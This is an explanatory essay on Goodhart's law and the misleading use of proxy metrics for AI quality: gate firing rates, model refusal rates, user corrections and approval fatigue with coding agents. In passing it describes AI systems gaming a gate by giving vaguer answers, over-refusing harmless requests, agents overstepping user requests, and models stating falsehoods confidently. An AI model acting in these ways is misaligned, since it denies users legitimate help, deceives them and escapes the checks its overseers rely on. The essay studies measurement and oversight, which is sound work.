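# Goodhart's law and proxy metrics for response quality: filter triggers, user corrections and scores

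## Proxies, targets and what Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a useful guide once people use it to control what it measures. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about the money supply, and others have since applied it to schools, policing, universities and machine learning. It is relevant to any organisation that cannot measure what it cares about and measures something related instead.

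Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions. An automatic check passes or blocks each response before it goes out. Each week, a dashboard shows managers how often the check blocked a response and how often a customer wrote back to say that the assistant had got something wrong. In one week, the assistant drafts 10,000 responses, and nobody reads them all. The check blocks 200, and customers correct 490 of the 9,800 that go out.

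The *goal* here is the real quality of the responses, meaning whether they are correct, useful and harmless. Each number on the dashboard is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the goal. The check is a *gate*, the term for any automatic or human check that blocks, stops or flags something when a condition is met. Each block is a *firing*, so the firing rate that week is 2 per cent. A *user correction* is a user's act of rejecting, repairing, interrupting or restating after a response. A proxy becomes a *target* when someone attaches rewards, penalties, selection or training to it, for instance a bonus for fewer firings, or a rule that the company releases whichever version of the assistant draws fewer corrections. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard people or an algorithm then search for ways to improve the number. A manager who mentions the firing rate in a meeting applies a little pressure,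 while a training run that tries millions of responses against the gate applies a great deal. Even without any pressure, 200 firings could come from a bad week of responses or from an oversensitive gate.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they set targets for an intermediate quantity they hoped to manage, the stock of money. There are several ways to count money, depending on which bank deposits are included, and each country tended to pick the measure whose past relationship with national income looked steadiest. In 1972 a Bank of England economist concluded that equations for how much money people and firms wish to hold were accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". Two years later Hacche re-examined that finding against newer data in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*,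 and the Bank acknowledged a significant and rather sudden shift in some of the equations.

By 1975 such relationships had broken down in many countries. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart acknowledges that the oil shock, the jump in inflation and the property boom and bust would have disturbed them anyway. But Goodhart found it remarkable that the worst breakdowns seemed to occur in the counts that central banks had made their targets. This prompted Goodhart's remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

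Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation, and the evidence was thin. If a bank picks a series for its excellent past fit, some of that fit is probably luck, so the chosen series' fit would tend to worsen most even if nobody had reacted to the target. Still, Goodhart has stood by the wording. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy, 2023), which he co-wrote, repeats it word for word in an analysis of algorithms that allocate resources such as consumer credit.

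The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the audit procedures then spreading through British universities. Strathern took the idea from Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and had called that Goodhart's law. The surrounding passage in Strathern's paper, which Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* reproduces, is about examinations and goes back to a 1792 proposal to mark all answers numerically. Its point is more specific than the quoted sentence. The more people expect a certain examination result, the less that result helps to distinguish between candidates. If nearly every student leaves with an upper-second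 degree, an employer learns little from seeing one. This can happen without anyone cheating, and even if the students have learned more.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a harsher conclusion at about the same time as Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, think that Campbell arguably preceded Goodhart. Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Officers who needed a higher rate could make it misleading by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. The rate also damaged justice through plea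 bargaining. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more of the unsolved burglaries on file, and the sociologist who had observed the practice believed that many of the confessions were false. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell disagree about what breaks down and why. For Goodhart, a relationship between two quantities breaks down when an authority uses one to control the other. Strathern argues that a measure loses its power to tell better from worse once it becomes a target. Campbell says the damage grows with every decision that depends on the indicator, and that it affects the activity behind the indicator as well as the indicator itself.

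These lead to three different predictions for the dashboard. If Goodhart is right, weeks with fewer firings will no longer reliably be weeks with fewer bad responses once managers start putting pressure on the firing rate. If Strathern is right, the firing rate will stop helping anyone choose between versions of the assistant once every version has to show almost no firings. If Campbell is right, staff will find ways to keep firings out of the log, and the responses themselves will change to suit the gate. Software people mostly quote Strathern's words under Goodhart's name, and alexwlchan, in *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, passes on a remark by Cat Hicks that they usually mean Campbell's law.

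Goodhart's later account also includes the authority that set the target. Because that authority wants to report success, it may change its own conduct or ignore it when others manipulate the result. In the company with the assistant, this would be the manager who owns the gate and quietly makes it less strict.

### Three complaints that people run together

Someone who says "Goodhart's law" about a dashboard may mean that the proxy was poor from the start. If the gate blocks responses that contain certain words, and those words are as common in good responses as in bad ones, the firing rate carried no information about quality even before it became a target. None of the three authors made this complaint. Strathern's "ceases" implies that the measure was once good, and Campbell thought that achievement tests could be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching. Steele (1999), in *What is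 Goodhart’s Law?*, says explicitly that the law does not concern spurious correlations, and uses wedding rings as an example. Ring sales forecast weddings and, less reliably, births. The regularity is real, but it depends on customs that people can drop. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and have children without marrying.

Steele's rings illustrate a different complaint, that a decent proxy became unreliable under pressure. Suppose the gate looks for the phrase "guaranteed refund", which at first appeared mostly in responses that misdescribed the company's refund policy. The developers want the gate to fire less often, so they instruct the assistant to avoid the phrase. The gate then fires less often, but the assistant still misdescribes the policy in other words. Quality hasn't changed, and the managers have lost a source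 of information about it. Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell all assert that this happens. It also fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect, in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. This can happen through any of four mechanisms, which range from noise in the proxy to manipulation by people with other aims.

The most serious complaint is that pursuing the proxy made the goal worse. Suppose the company trains the assistant against the gate, and the assistant starts answering every question about refunds with vague advice to consult the website. The number of firings falls again, but customers who used to get a usable answer no longer do. Of the three wordings, only Campbell's covers this, and Campbell wrote of distortion without claiming that the net result is always a loss. Goodhart's sentence would still be true if the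 link between money and incomes vanished and inflation did not change. Strathern's sentence does not imply harm either, although the paper containing it does: according to its abstract, audit "jeopardizes the life it audits".

A manager who sees only the dashboard cannot tell whether quality stayed the same or fell, because the firing rate drops in both cases. Telling them apart requires judging a sample of responses from before and after the change by some other means. The result affects what to do next. A gate that was useless from the start needs replacing, but one that developers have learned to avoid may become useful again if they are no longer under pressure to reduce firings. If trying to reduce firings is itself doing damage, the first step is to stop trying.

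### What is wrong with pursuing a proxy

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) is about what metrics do to the people who pursue them. Value capture happens when someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming encounters a simplified version of them, typically a metric, and that version, unaltered, comes to dominate their reasoning. In one example, two friends on a European holiday skip the opera because it earns them too few steps on their Fitbits. In another, law students who might once have weighed schools with different missions simply want the highest-ranked one. Nguyen objects that these people hand over the work of deciding what they care about, which is a core part of governing themselves, and likens the result to buying values "off the rack". The objection applies even when people consent, though Nguyen allows that the loss may sometimes be worth accepting.

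Value capture takes more than using a proxy or responding to incentives. Someone who aims at a daily step count for a few months, then asks whether they feel better and drops the count if they don't, still controls how they use it. Law school administrators chased the rankings because donations and applications depended on them, but their own values may not have changed. The kind of value capture that best fits a dashboard is what Nguyen calls application capture, in which a team still sincerely describes its aim as helpful answers but settles every decision by the firing rate.

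This can happen even when no reward depends on the measure. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its compilers warned loudly that it was a gross oversimplification, and no concrete benefit depended on the score, but governments still became intensely concerned with their places in it. A company that shows its staff a number every week may therefore create some pressure even if nothing depends on it.

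In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth agrees that something goes wrong in Nguyen's cases but finds it unclear what. Proxies distort our values by definition because they leave things out, which also makes them usable. Neth asks when maximising a proxy leads to a bad outcome by the standard of the full goal. The answer builds on a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

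In the model, a state of the world is a list of features. True utility depends on all of them, while the proxy depends on only some. Every feature uses resources, which are limited, and each has a floor below which it cannot go. If the proxy is fully maximised, every feature it omits ends up at its floor. This is because, if an omitted feature were still above its floor, one could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy counts. The proxy would then rise, so it had not yet reached its maximum.

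Whether that is bad depends on the starting point. Neth's example has two features, x and y, neither of which can go below zero, and a resource limit of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. (For the assistant, x could stand for freedom from filter triggers and y for usefulness to the customer.) Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, with a true utility of 4.25. This is a loss for someone who started at x = 3 and y = 3, with a true utility of 6, but a small gain for someone who started at x = 2 and y = 2, with a true utility of 4. In both cases the result is far below the best attainable true utility, about 6.64.

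Neth turns this into two conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds when the best attainable states all keep some omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome, but it may still improve on the present. *Actual Balance*, which is stronger, holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then makes things worse than they are today. Neth prefers these conditions to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, which excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get.

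The theorem concerns the end point of maximisation. It does not show how soon the damage starts, and Neth accepts that a proxy may do no harm if people do not optimise it too hard. In the model, a team with spare resources can reduce firings without reducing usefulness. Once those resources run out, the team can reduce firings further only by giving up some usefulness.

Neth offers the result as a decision-theoretic vindication of the idea that value capture is often bad, but it vindicates only part of that idea. A team that thinks only about the firing rate could, from a poor enough start, still end up with better responses, and Nguyen's objection that it had stopped judging quality for itself would still apply. Conversely, a team that knows what its customers need but has signed a contract to minimise firings is not captured in Nguyen's sense, and may do exactly the damage Neth describes.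 For the narrower question of whether a better number means better responses, Neth's approach is more useful than Nguyen's because it depends on things a team can investigate: which qualities of a response the proxy omits, how much of them the responses have now, and how hard anyone intends to optimise the proxy.

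## What the number of times a gate fires can tell you

In a later week the company's assistant again drafts 10,000 responses, and this time the gate blocks 590. Nobody has tied a bonus to that number or trained the assistant against it, so Goodhart's law doesn't apply. The number is still hard to interpret, because a gate fires both on bad responses and on good ones it mistakes for bad.

Three quantities determine how often it does each. *Prevalence* (p) is the share of all responses that are really bad, whether or not the gate fires. *Sensitivity* (s) is the share of bad responses on which the gate fires, and the *false positive rate* (f) is the share of good responses on which it fires. Bad responses make up a fraction p of the total and the gate catches a fraction s of them, which contributes p × s to the firing rate. Good responses make up the remaining 1 − p, and the gate fires on a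 fraction f of those. So:

firing rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

The company observes the left-hand side, 5.9 per cent. It does not observe any of the three quantities on the right, and many combinations of them give the same answer. Here are three:

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad responses among the 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Bad responses blocked | 400 | 160 | 500 |
| Good responses blocked | 190 | 430 | 90 |
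| **Total firings** | **590** | **590** | **590** |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 4.4% | 1% |
| Precision | 68% | 27% | 85% |
| Bad responses sent to customers | 100 | 40 | 500 |

*Precision* is the share of firings that were justified. In Case B, almost three in four blocks are mistakes, yet customers receive the fewest bad responses. In Case C, most of the gate's blocks are justified, but customers receive 500 bad responses. A manager who reviewed only blocked responses would think the gate in Case C works well, because the bad responses it let through would not be in the review. Telling the cases apart requires sampling both passed and blocked responses.

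The firing rate alone puts no limit on how bad the responses are. All 10,000 could be good, with a gate that fires on 5.9 per cent of good responses, or all 10,000 could be bad, with a gate that catches 5.9 per cent of bad ones. If the company knew the gate's sensitivity and false positive rate, it could rearrange the formula and work out the prevalence:

p = (firing rate − f) / (s − f)

With s at 80 per cent and f at 2 per cent, this gives a prevalence of 5 per cent, as in Case A. But if the false positive rate f is really 4.4 per cent, the same 590 firings imply a prevalence of 2 per cent, as in Case B. Because good responses greatly outnumber bad ones, a small error in f changes the estimated number of bad ones from 500 to 200.

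The formula also shows when the count is informative. If prevalence rises by one percentage point and the gate behaves as before, the firing rate rises by s − f percentage points. Statisticians call this difference Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect gate and 0 for one that fires on good and bad responses at the same rate. In Case A it is 0.78, so if prevalence doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, firings would rise from 590 to 980. A sudden jump in firings is therefore a good reason to investigate, if nobody has changed the gate.

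### Two opposite readings of a high count

In Case B, the gate was not usually right, so the count of 590 firings mainly reflects an oversensitive gate. If managers assume that the gate was usually right, one may conclude from the count that the gate is doing valuable work, and another that the assistant is performing poorly. Counts of automatic reactor shutdowns can lead to the same disagreement.

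In *The Gate Fired 198 Times. I Called It "Working."*, the software developer Joseph Yeo describes making the first manager's mistake. Yeo had built a coding agent, a program that writes software, tests it and tries again. A gate checked certain code before the agent could commit it, and sent rejected code back for another attempt. The gate blocked 198 pieces of code, which Yeo took as evidence that it was working well. Yeo then read the blocked code and compared each piece with the acceptance criteria for its task, which covered the required tests and behaviour and any stated constraints. A large share already met the criteria. In a typical mistaken block, the code passed every test but had an internal structure that the gate did not recognise.

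Yeo gives no exact share, so the gate's precision is unknown, and one developer's account cannot show how common the problem is. The account is more useful for showing how the mistake went unnoticed. Yeo had tested the gate only on code it should reject, which could reveal poor sensitivity but not a high false positive rate. Retries were also misleading, because a blocked attempt followed by an accepted one looked like an improvement, when often the agent had only rewritten the same behaviour in a form the gate would accept. Because the gate checked each new attempt, a single misjudged task could add several firings to the total.

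Looking back, Yeo found the retries more informative than the number of times the gate fired. The agent tended to run into the same defect until it fixed it if the block was justified, and to rewrite the code without changing its behaviour if the block was a mistake. Yeo presents this as a tendency in one system, and it depends on having automatic retries to examine.

Engineers at the ride-hailing company Uber draw the same distinction in *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), which describes a gate that screens messages to and from the company's AI agents. They monitor how often the gate allows and blocks messages, but warn that these rates "are not themselves estimates of false-positive or false-negative rates". Estimating those error rates requires examples with known labels, or samples that someone has judged independently.

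Their test results show how badly a block count can rank two gates. Pal and colleagues tried several versions of the gate on 2,000 labelled messages. A version that worked from a list of forbidden requests caught 51.0 per cent of the messages it should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 8.7 per cent of the legitimate ones. A version that worked from a refined list of permitted requests caught 95.3 per cent and wrongly blocked 3.6 per cent. Now apply those rates to 10,000 messages, of which 500 deserve blocking. The forbidden-list gate would fire about 1,080 times and miss 245 of the 500. The permitted-list gate would fire about 820 times and miss about 24. The much worse gate has the higher count. (Most of the test messages were synthetic, so the rates in live traffic will differ.)

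Reviewing the firings individually still leaves some ambiguity, because the reviewers have to decide what counts as bad. Some of Uber's test messages combined a legitimate request with a forbidden one, and the gate blocked 92.2 per cent of these. The same decisions give the gate a false positive rate of 17.1 per cent if these mixed messages are classed as legitimate and 3.6 per cent if they are classed as forbidden.

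### How the count can fall when the assistant has not improved

The simplest way to reduce firings is to make the gate less strict. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for such a change. Claude Code is the AI company's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier, instead of the user, decides whether the agent may take a risky action. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower step then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the filter alone had a false positive rate of 8.5 per cent, and adding the slower step cut this to 0.4 per cent. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, adding the slower step also raised the share that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

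Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the filter alone would fire about 860 times and the full system about 48 times, a drop of 94 per cent, although the agent behaves the same in both cases. The number of dangerous actions that get through would rise from slightly under one to nearly two. Anthropic thought this was worthwhile for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, and that may well be right. But the 17 per cent miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Those cases also came from sessions in which somebody noticed a problem, so the sample leaves out any that went unnoticed.

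Some designers partly set a gate's firing rate in advance. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a gate that gives each proposed action a risk score. They set each threshold so that only a chosen fraction of the scores from safe runs exceed it. The number of firings then partly reflects how many false alarms the designers were willing to accept.

Such a change can be reasonable but hard to assess from outside. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that passed certain queries to a less capable model. The company said that it had tuned them conservatively and that they fired in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. A gate with low precision can be the right choice when a false alarm gives the user a weaker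 model's answer but a miss might help someone develop a biological weapon.

In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt more harmless uses, retrained it, and reported about 85 per cent fewer biology-related firings in its tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) later relayed that figure, along with a drop of roughly 60 per cent in cybersecurity firings per session for some users, as part of the company's announcement that it had improved its safeguards. Fewer firings are an improvement for a nurse who wants help interpreting a lab result, but the 85 per cent figure doesn't measure whether the gate protects as well as it did. Anthropic said that the new classifier still generally fired on dangerous content, though it did not publish a miss rate.

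Easier questions also reduce the count. If customers spend a week asking mostly about opening hours, the prevalence in Case A might drop from 5 to 3 per cent, which would reduce firings from 590 to 434. Customers would receive fewer bad responses that week, but the assistant would be no better at answering the questions it had previously answered badly.

How often Fable 5's safeguards fire depends heavily on the traffic. They fired in few ordinary sessions, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how they disrupted independent tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy dropped from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8 per cent for tasks the model handled itself, 17.6 per cent for tasks the safeguards diverted and 22.0 per cent overall. If the overall figure is a plain average over tasks, the safeguards diverted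 about 15 per cent of them. An average over all users would be a poor guide to how often the gate will interrupt a biologist's work in a day.

The company can also lower the count by running fewer checks. If the gate in Case A examines only every second response, it will fire about 295 times. Its firing rate among checked responses will not change, but a dashboard that shows only the total will look much better. In Claude Code's auto mode, most actions never reach the classifier, because Anthropic exempts edits inside the user's project and tools that only read files. Each new exemption removes some possible firings. The rate also depends on whether the company counts checks or sessions. If each session contains 20 checks, a gate that fires independently on a quarter of one per cent of checks will fire in about 5 per cent of sessions.

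Finally, the responses may become vaguer, as when the assistant stopped giving definite answers about refunds. A manager is most likely to mistake this change for progress, because the responses changed while the gate stayed the same.

### Refusal rates in AI models

An AI model's refusal of a request also counts as a gate firing. The gate, which may be the model itself or a separate classifier that screens its traffic, classifies requests as good or bad. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and its rate is this gate's false positive rate. A needless refusal is also a useless response, so every false positive directly lowers quality.

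Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, measured refusals by 19 models that were available in May 2026. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ mainly in the protein involved. The harmless version concerns a human protein with no security flag, and the intermediate version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The "dual-use" version concerns a toxin or a protein from an organism under tight legal control. The researchers put every prompt to every model five times. On the harmless versions, refusal rates ran from 0 to 91.5 per cent. These five models show how little the overall rate reveals:

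| Model (developer) | Refused, harmless | Refused, dual-use | Refused, all three versions | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |

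A model can refuse often without being cautious. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any of the other 18 models, but its refusal rate would rise by less than four percentage points if its users switched from asking only harmless questions to asking only dual-use ones. You can therefore infer almost nothing about a request from its refusal. Grok 4.20 refused half as often and was far better at distinguishing between the two kinds of question.

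A rising refusal rate can look like stricter safety even when the additional refusals are mostly of harmless prompts. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, the overall refusal rate rose from 75.0 to 90.9 per cent, but Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so later models could not improve on those. Opus 4.6 behaved almost exactly like 4.5. Opus 4.7 then began to refuse 23 more prompts in most trials, of which 21 were harmless and two were intermediate.

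These scores treat refusing a dual-use prompt as correct, which is debatable, since those prompts describe legitimate research. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote another 15 prompts that openly ask for something harmful and that any well-behaved model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused these in 96 per cent of trials. If these prompts, rather than the dual-use ones, are taken as the requests a model should refuse, Gemini's Youden's J rises from a poor 0.13 to an excellent 0.92. Grok 4.20 scores highest by either standard. Gemini also gave partial, hedged answers to 64 per cent of the dual-use prompts, and these are not counted as gate firings in a plain count of refusals. The prompts all come from one specialised field, so none of these figures measures over-refusal in everyday use.

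A single refusal rate can also combine refusals from several gates. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, logged blocks by a provider's classifier separately from refusals by the model, because nothing the user says next can undo a classifier's block. Retraining the model to be less cautious would not remove the block either. Weidener and colleagues counted both as refusals. On their 15 openly harmful prompts, every refusal by Anthropic's models was a block by a content filter. They suspect that filters also caused some of the refusals in the main test, because 99.8 per cent of the refusals by Anthropic's models in that test gave the same kind of reason, as if from a small set of templates.

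### Removals and prevalence in content moderation

Social media platforms have faced this problem for longer, and they have too many posts for anyone to read them all. A platform's automatic filters and human moderators are its gate, and each removal is a firing. If a platform removes twice as many posts for hate speech as it did last year, its moderation may have improved, its users may be posting more hate speech, or its filters may be removing more posts that break no rule.

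Meta has partly addressed this by publishing two kinds of number. It counts the pieces of content it acted on, and it estimates what it calls prevalence by having reviewers judge a sample of what users saw. YouTube publishes its removals alongside a "violative view rate", the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking videos.

Prevalence in this sense, unlike the prevalence in the formula, describes what users see after the gate has acted. It counts views instead of items, so one post with a million views matters more than a thousand posts that nobody opened. The nearest equivalent for the company's assistant is the share of bad responses among the 9,410 that reach customers. That share is 1.1 per cent in Case A, 0.4 per cent in Case B and 5.3 per cent in Case C, even though the gate fired 590 times in each.

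The prevalence estimate doesn't account for posts that a filter wrongly removed, because users never see them. A platform could therefore lower its prevalence by removing far too much. Finding those mistakes requires examining the removed posts. Successful appeals reveal some of them, but many people whose posts are removed never appeal. Prevalence also depends on the platform's rules. If the platform starts permitting a kind of insult that it used to forbid, both removals and prevalence will drop, even though users will see at least as many insults as before.

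### When people stop reading the warnings

Some gates refer a response to a person instead of blocking it, so the protection they give depends on what that person does. Suppose the gate in Case A only warns a reviewer, who heeds nine out of ten justified warnings. Of the 400 bad responses it flags, 360 never go out. The company then makes the gate stricter, and it flags 450 of the 500 bad responses but also 20 per cent of the good ones. The reviewer now gets 2,350 warnings a week, of which 81 per cent are false alarms. If this wears the reviewer down and they heed only half of the justified warnings, the stricter gate stops 225 bad responses instead of 360.

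Those numbers are invented, but many people who use coding agents share the worry behind them. By default, Claude Code asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that users approve 93 per cent of these requests, and that people develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. The 93 per cent is weak evidence of fatigue on its own, because a perfectly attentive user would approve exactly that many if 93 per cent of the requests were harmless. To show that users are approving requests they should reject, we would need the approval rate for harmful requests.

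Developers say they approve agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than the others. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the survey cannot show that the number of requests caused the inattention. The reasons software practitioners gave in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) fit the fatigue explanation better. They said they gave up on reviewing the information in permission requests because of time pressure, tiredness or sheer volume.

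There is also some evidence of harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and attributes 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users switch on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. Incident reports include only the occasions when something went wrong, so they cannot show how risky automatic approval is, but they do suggest that attention is only part of the problem. In 31 cases, the request showed users a command but not its effect on their files, so even a careful reader could have approved it.

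Reducing the number of warnings doesn't always make people more careful, so the number doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants with no professional software background each supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another group first set standing rules, such as "always ask before spending money", and so received only 10.9 requests on average. This group blocked less of the overreach, by 20.1 percentage points, and its participants personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

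Yan's result counts against the simple version of the fatigue argument, in which each extra warning uses up some attention. It is only weak evidence against the idea that hundreds of warnings a day dull people's judgement, because 18 requests is a light load. The two groups also differed in more than the number of requests. People who had just written their own rules may have felt protected by them already, though the study was not designed to isolate this effect.

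Habitual approval also makes it harder to measure a gate's accuracy. If a company counts every overridden warning as a false alarm, and reviewers override warnings without reading them, the gate will appear to have very low precision however good it is. The company may then loosen a gate that was right.

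## What user corrections and user silence can tell you

The other number on the company's dashboard depends on its customers. In the week when 9,800 responses went out, customers corrected 490 of them, a correction rate of 5 per cent. Like a gate, a customer can miss a bad response or object to a good one. A customer can also recognise a bad response and keep quiet about it. A failure therefore enters the count only if the customer notices it and then says so. Other corrections follow no failure at all, because the customer changed their mind, left something out of the question or misread the answer. So:

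correction rate = (failure rate × chance that the user notices × chance that a user who notices says so) + rate of corrections that follow no failure

The company observes only the total. Here are invented figures for three weeks, with 9,800 responses reaching customers in each:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed responses | 980 | 1,470 | 784 |
| Failures that customers notice | 588 (60%) | 441 (30%) | 588 (75%) |
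| Noticed failures that customers report | 392 (2 in 3) | 294 (2 in 3) | 490 (5 in 6) |
| Corrections that follow no failure | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| **Total corrections** | **490** | **392** | **588** |
| Failures that nobody reports | 588 | 1,176 | 294 |

Suppose that before Week 2 the developers make the assistant sound more confident. It used to give an obviously muddled answer about refunds, but now it invents a plausible policy. Failures rise by 50%, but customers notice a smaller share of them, so corrections fall by 20% and the number of unreported failures doubles. Before Week 3 the developers have the assistant quote the relevant policy beside each answer, which prevents some mistakes and makes the rest easier to spot. They also add a button for reporting errors. Week 3 has 20% fewer failures than Week 1 but 20% more corrections. Ranking the weeks by fewest corrections would therefore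 put Week 2, which had the most failures, first and Week 3, which had the fewest, last.

The number of corrections would be a good guide to failures if the chances of users noticing and reporting them stayed the same. In Week 1, 40 per cent of failures led to a correction. If that share held, each one-point rise in the correction rate would mean a 2.5-point rise in the failure rate. But the share depends on the customers, the product and the responses. A company usually knows when it has changed the settings of its own gate, but it may not know that its customers have become less attentive or that the assistant's mistakes have become harder to spot. The same difficulty affects any system that a person can overrule, including a self-driving car whose safety driver can take the wheel.

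### Failures that draw no reaction

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how many failures users leave unreported. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their transcripts. Potts and Sudhof excluded immediate refusals and conversations marked as adversarial or explicit, then drew a random sample of 100,000 English-language conversations. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

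The model tagged 62,557 conversations as failures. In 7,632 of these (12 per cent), the failure was visible, meaning the user corrected the AI, complained or restated the request. In 49,368 (79 per cent), it was invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The remaining 5,557 (9 per cent) were mixed, meaning the user reacted to some problems and missed others.

Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor that relies on complaints and corrections would catch just 12 per cent of failures. It would also flag the mixed conversations, raising the share to 21 per cent, but would miss part of what went wrong in them. The 21 per cent is a rough estimate of the chance that a user notices a failure multiplied by the chance that they then say so, counted per conversation instead of per response.

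Three patterns of invisible failure were each more common than visible failures. In the "walkaway", the user stops replying although the AI has not met their need. In the "silent mismatch", the AI competently answers a different question from the one the user meant. In the "confidence trap", the AI states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. Making errors easier to spot would expose more confidence traps, because those users haven't noticed the failure, but it would do little about walkaways in which the user already knows the answer is bad.

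The finding that 79 per cent of failures are invisible depends heavily on conversations with only one user message, which make up 63 per cent of the sample. In these, the user never wrote anything in which a reaction could appear. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share drops to 50 per cent. That figure is more useful for judging how often people who carry on talking don't react to a failure, while 79 per cent is closer to what a monitor would miss across all traffic.

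Abrupt endings count towards failure. The tagging instructions for a walkaway include the phrase "the absence of a signal IS the signal". They also require an unresolved goal, but a user who got what they needed and closed the window leaves the same silence. Whether the conversation is tagged as a success or a walkaway then depends on the model's opinion of the last response.

It is unclear how far to trust that opinion. Three language models first labelled each conversation with up to 63 signals, such as a factual error or a repeated request. Opus 4.6 then made its decision from a short report of those signals, without rereading the conversation. On a test set of 10,000 conversations, another model, GPT-5.4, followed the same procedure and agreed with Opus 4.6 about 94 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.84. But both models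 had read the same report, and when they worked from the transcripts instead, kappa fell to 0.62 overall, and from 0.83 to 0.46 for the "invisible" label. These figures compare the models only with each other, not with people, so they can't show that the tags are right.

Potts and Sudhof also tested whether the findings were specific to old models. They had four newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the prompts from 2,000 conversations in which the user had sent only one message. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent. Most of the remaining failures were again tagged invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user read the new responses.

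The size of the improvement is uncertain too. Potts and Sudhof thought their tagging worked partly because the taggers were much more capable than the models that wrote the original responses. In the re-run, the taggers were judging their own answers and those of similar models. If Opus 4.6 gives a wrong answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge, it is likely to miss the mistake when tagging too.

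Even if the exact shares are wrong, the study gives a reason to distrust comparisons of user corrections across different kinds of work. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where code that doesn't run shows the user there was a mistake. Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing. If a company found more corrections of its coding assistant than of its writing assistant, the reason might only be that code is easier to check.

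### Why skilled users may correct more

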